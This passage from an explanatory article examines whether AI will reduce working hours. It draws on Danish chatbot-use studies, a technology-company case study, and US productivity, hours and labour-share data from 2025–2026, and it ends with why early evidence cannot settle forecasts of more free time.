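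In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saved at 3%, or about an hour of Denmark's standard 37-hour week. Among users, 85% said they spent saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. AI had created some of these other tasks. For instance, teachers, including some who had never used a chatbot, now spent time detecting homework that students had written with one.

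Official records may miss unpaid evening work that a time diary would include. A smaller study suggests that this could matter. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan spent eight months observing and interviewing staff at an American technology company with 200 employees. Counts reports for the University of California that people who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. A study of one company can't show how common this is, but it shows how total working time can grow even as each task takes less time.

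AI could also reduce the total amount of work by leaving some people without jobs while everyone else still works a full week. American researchers found that employment of young workers had fallen since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots, so AI may not have been the cause.

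### American productivity, hours and pay in 2026

If AI were about to free large amounts of time, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than the average since 2007 but slightly below the 2.3% a year that ITIF gives for 1947 to 2007. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it expresses one quarter's growth, about 0.9%, as a yearly rate. Such rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

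Economists disagree about how much of the recent growth is due to AI. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February that the benefits had started to arrive, citing a doubling of productivity growth in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Federal Reserve economists were more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effect was still small and that the pickup probably came from causes older than generative AI. They noted that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Furman told Yicai that AI might account for about half a percentage point of the roughly 14% rise in productivity since 2019.

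AI has had a clearer effect on spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effect of the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because roughly three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the effect was about 0.6%. These estimates leave out any productivity gains from using AI, and Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". Building data centres creates work, and it will bring more free time only if the computers in them later save labour.

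Working hours have shown little sign of a new decline. The average paid week in American private-sector jobs was about 34 hours in 2025, the same as in 2010.

Workers' share of US income has fallen to a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all income from production in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). A second official measure, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

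If workers still received 63.9%, their hourly pay would be about 21% higher at today's productivity. Going by Boppart and Krusell's estimate, a raise of that size would shorten a 40-hour week by about an hour and a half. Most of the decline in the share came before 2022, so chatbots can't have caused it. But if the decline continues, even rapid productivity growth may do little to help people who live on their wages work less.

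### Why the first years cannot settle the forecast

Important technologies often take decades to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth sped up in the following decade. Firms first have to train people and reorganise, which takes up working time before it raises output. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises.

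Humlum and Vestergaard found signs of such a phase. About 26% of the new tasks AI had created involved fitting it into the workplace, for instance by writing rules for its use. Firms should need less of that work once the tools are in place. Another 35% involved checking AI's output and dealing with ethical and legal questions. This work may last longer, depending on how reliable AI becomes.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The American diaries end in 2023 and the Danish records in 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. A tool that saves an hour a week is weak evidence about the effects of one that could do the whole job, which is what Musk and Gates have in mind.

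Early studies suggest that whether saved time becomes time off may depend on whether employers promise it in advance. In the four-day-week trials, employers promised the day off first and then looked for ways to save time, and working hours fell. In Danish workplaces, where employers made no such promise, chatbots saved some time, but most people used it for more work. The firms that volunteered for the trials were unusual, so the promise may not be the only reason for the difference. Researchers could test this by introducing the same AI tools at similar workplaces and randomly choosing which ones give staff the saved time as time off.
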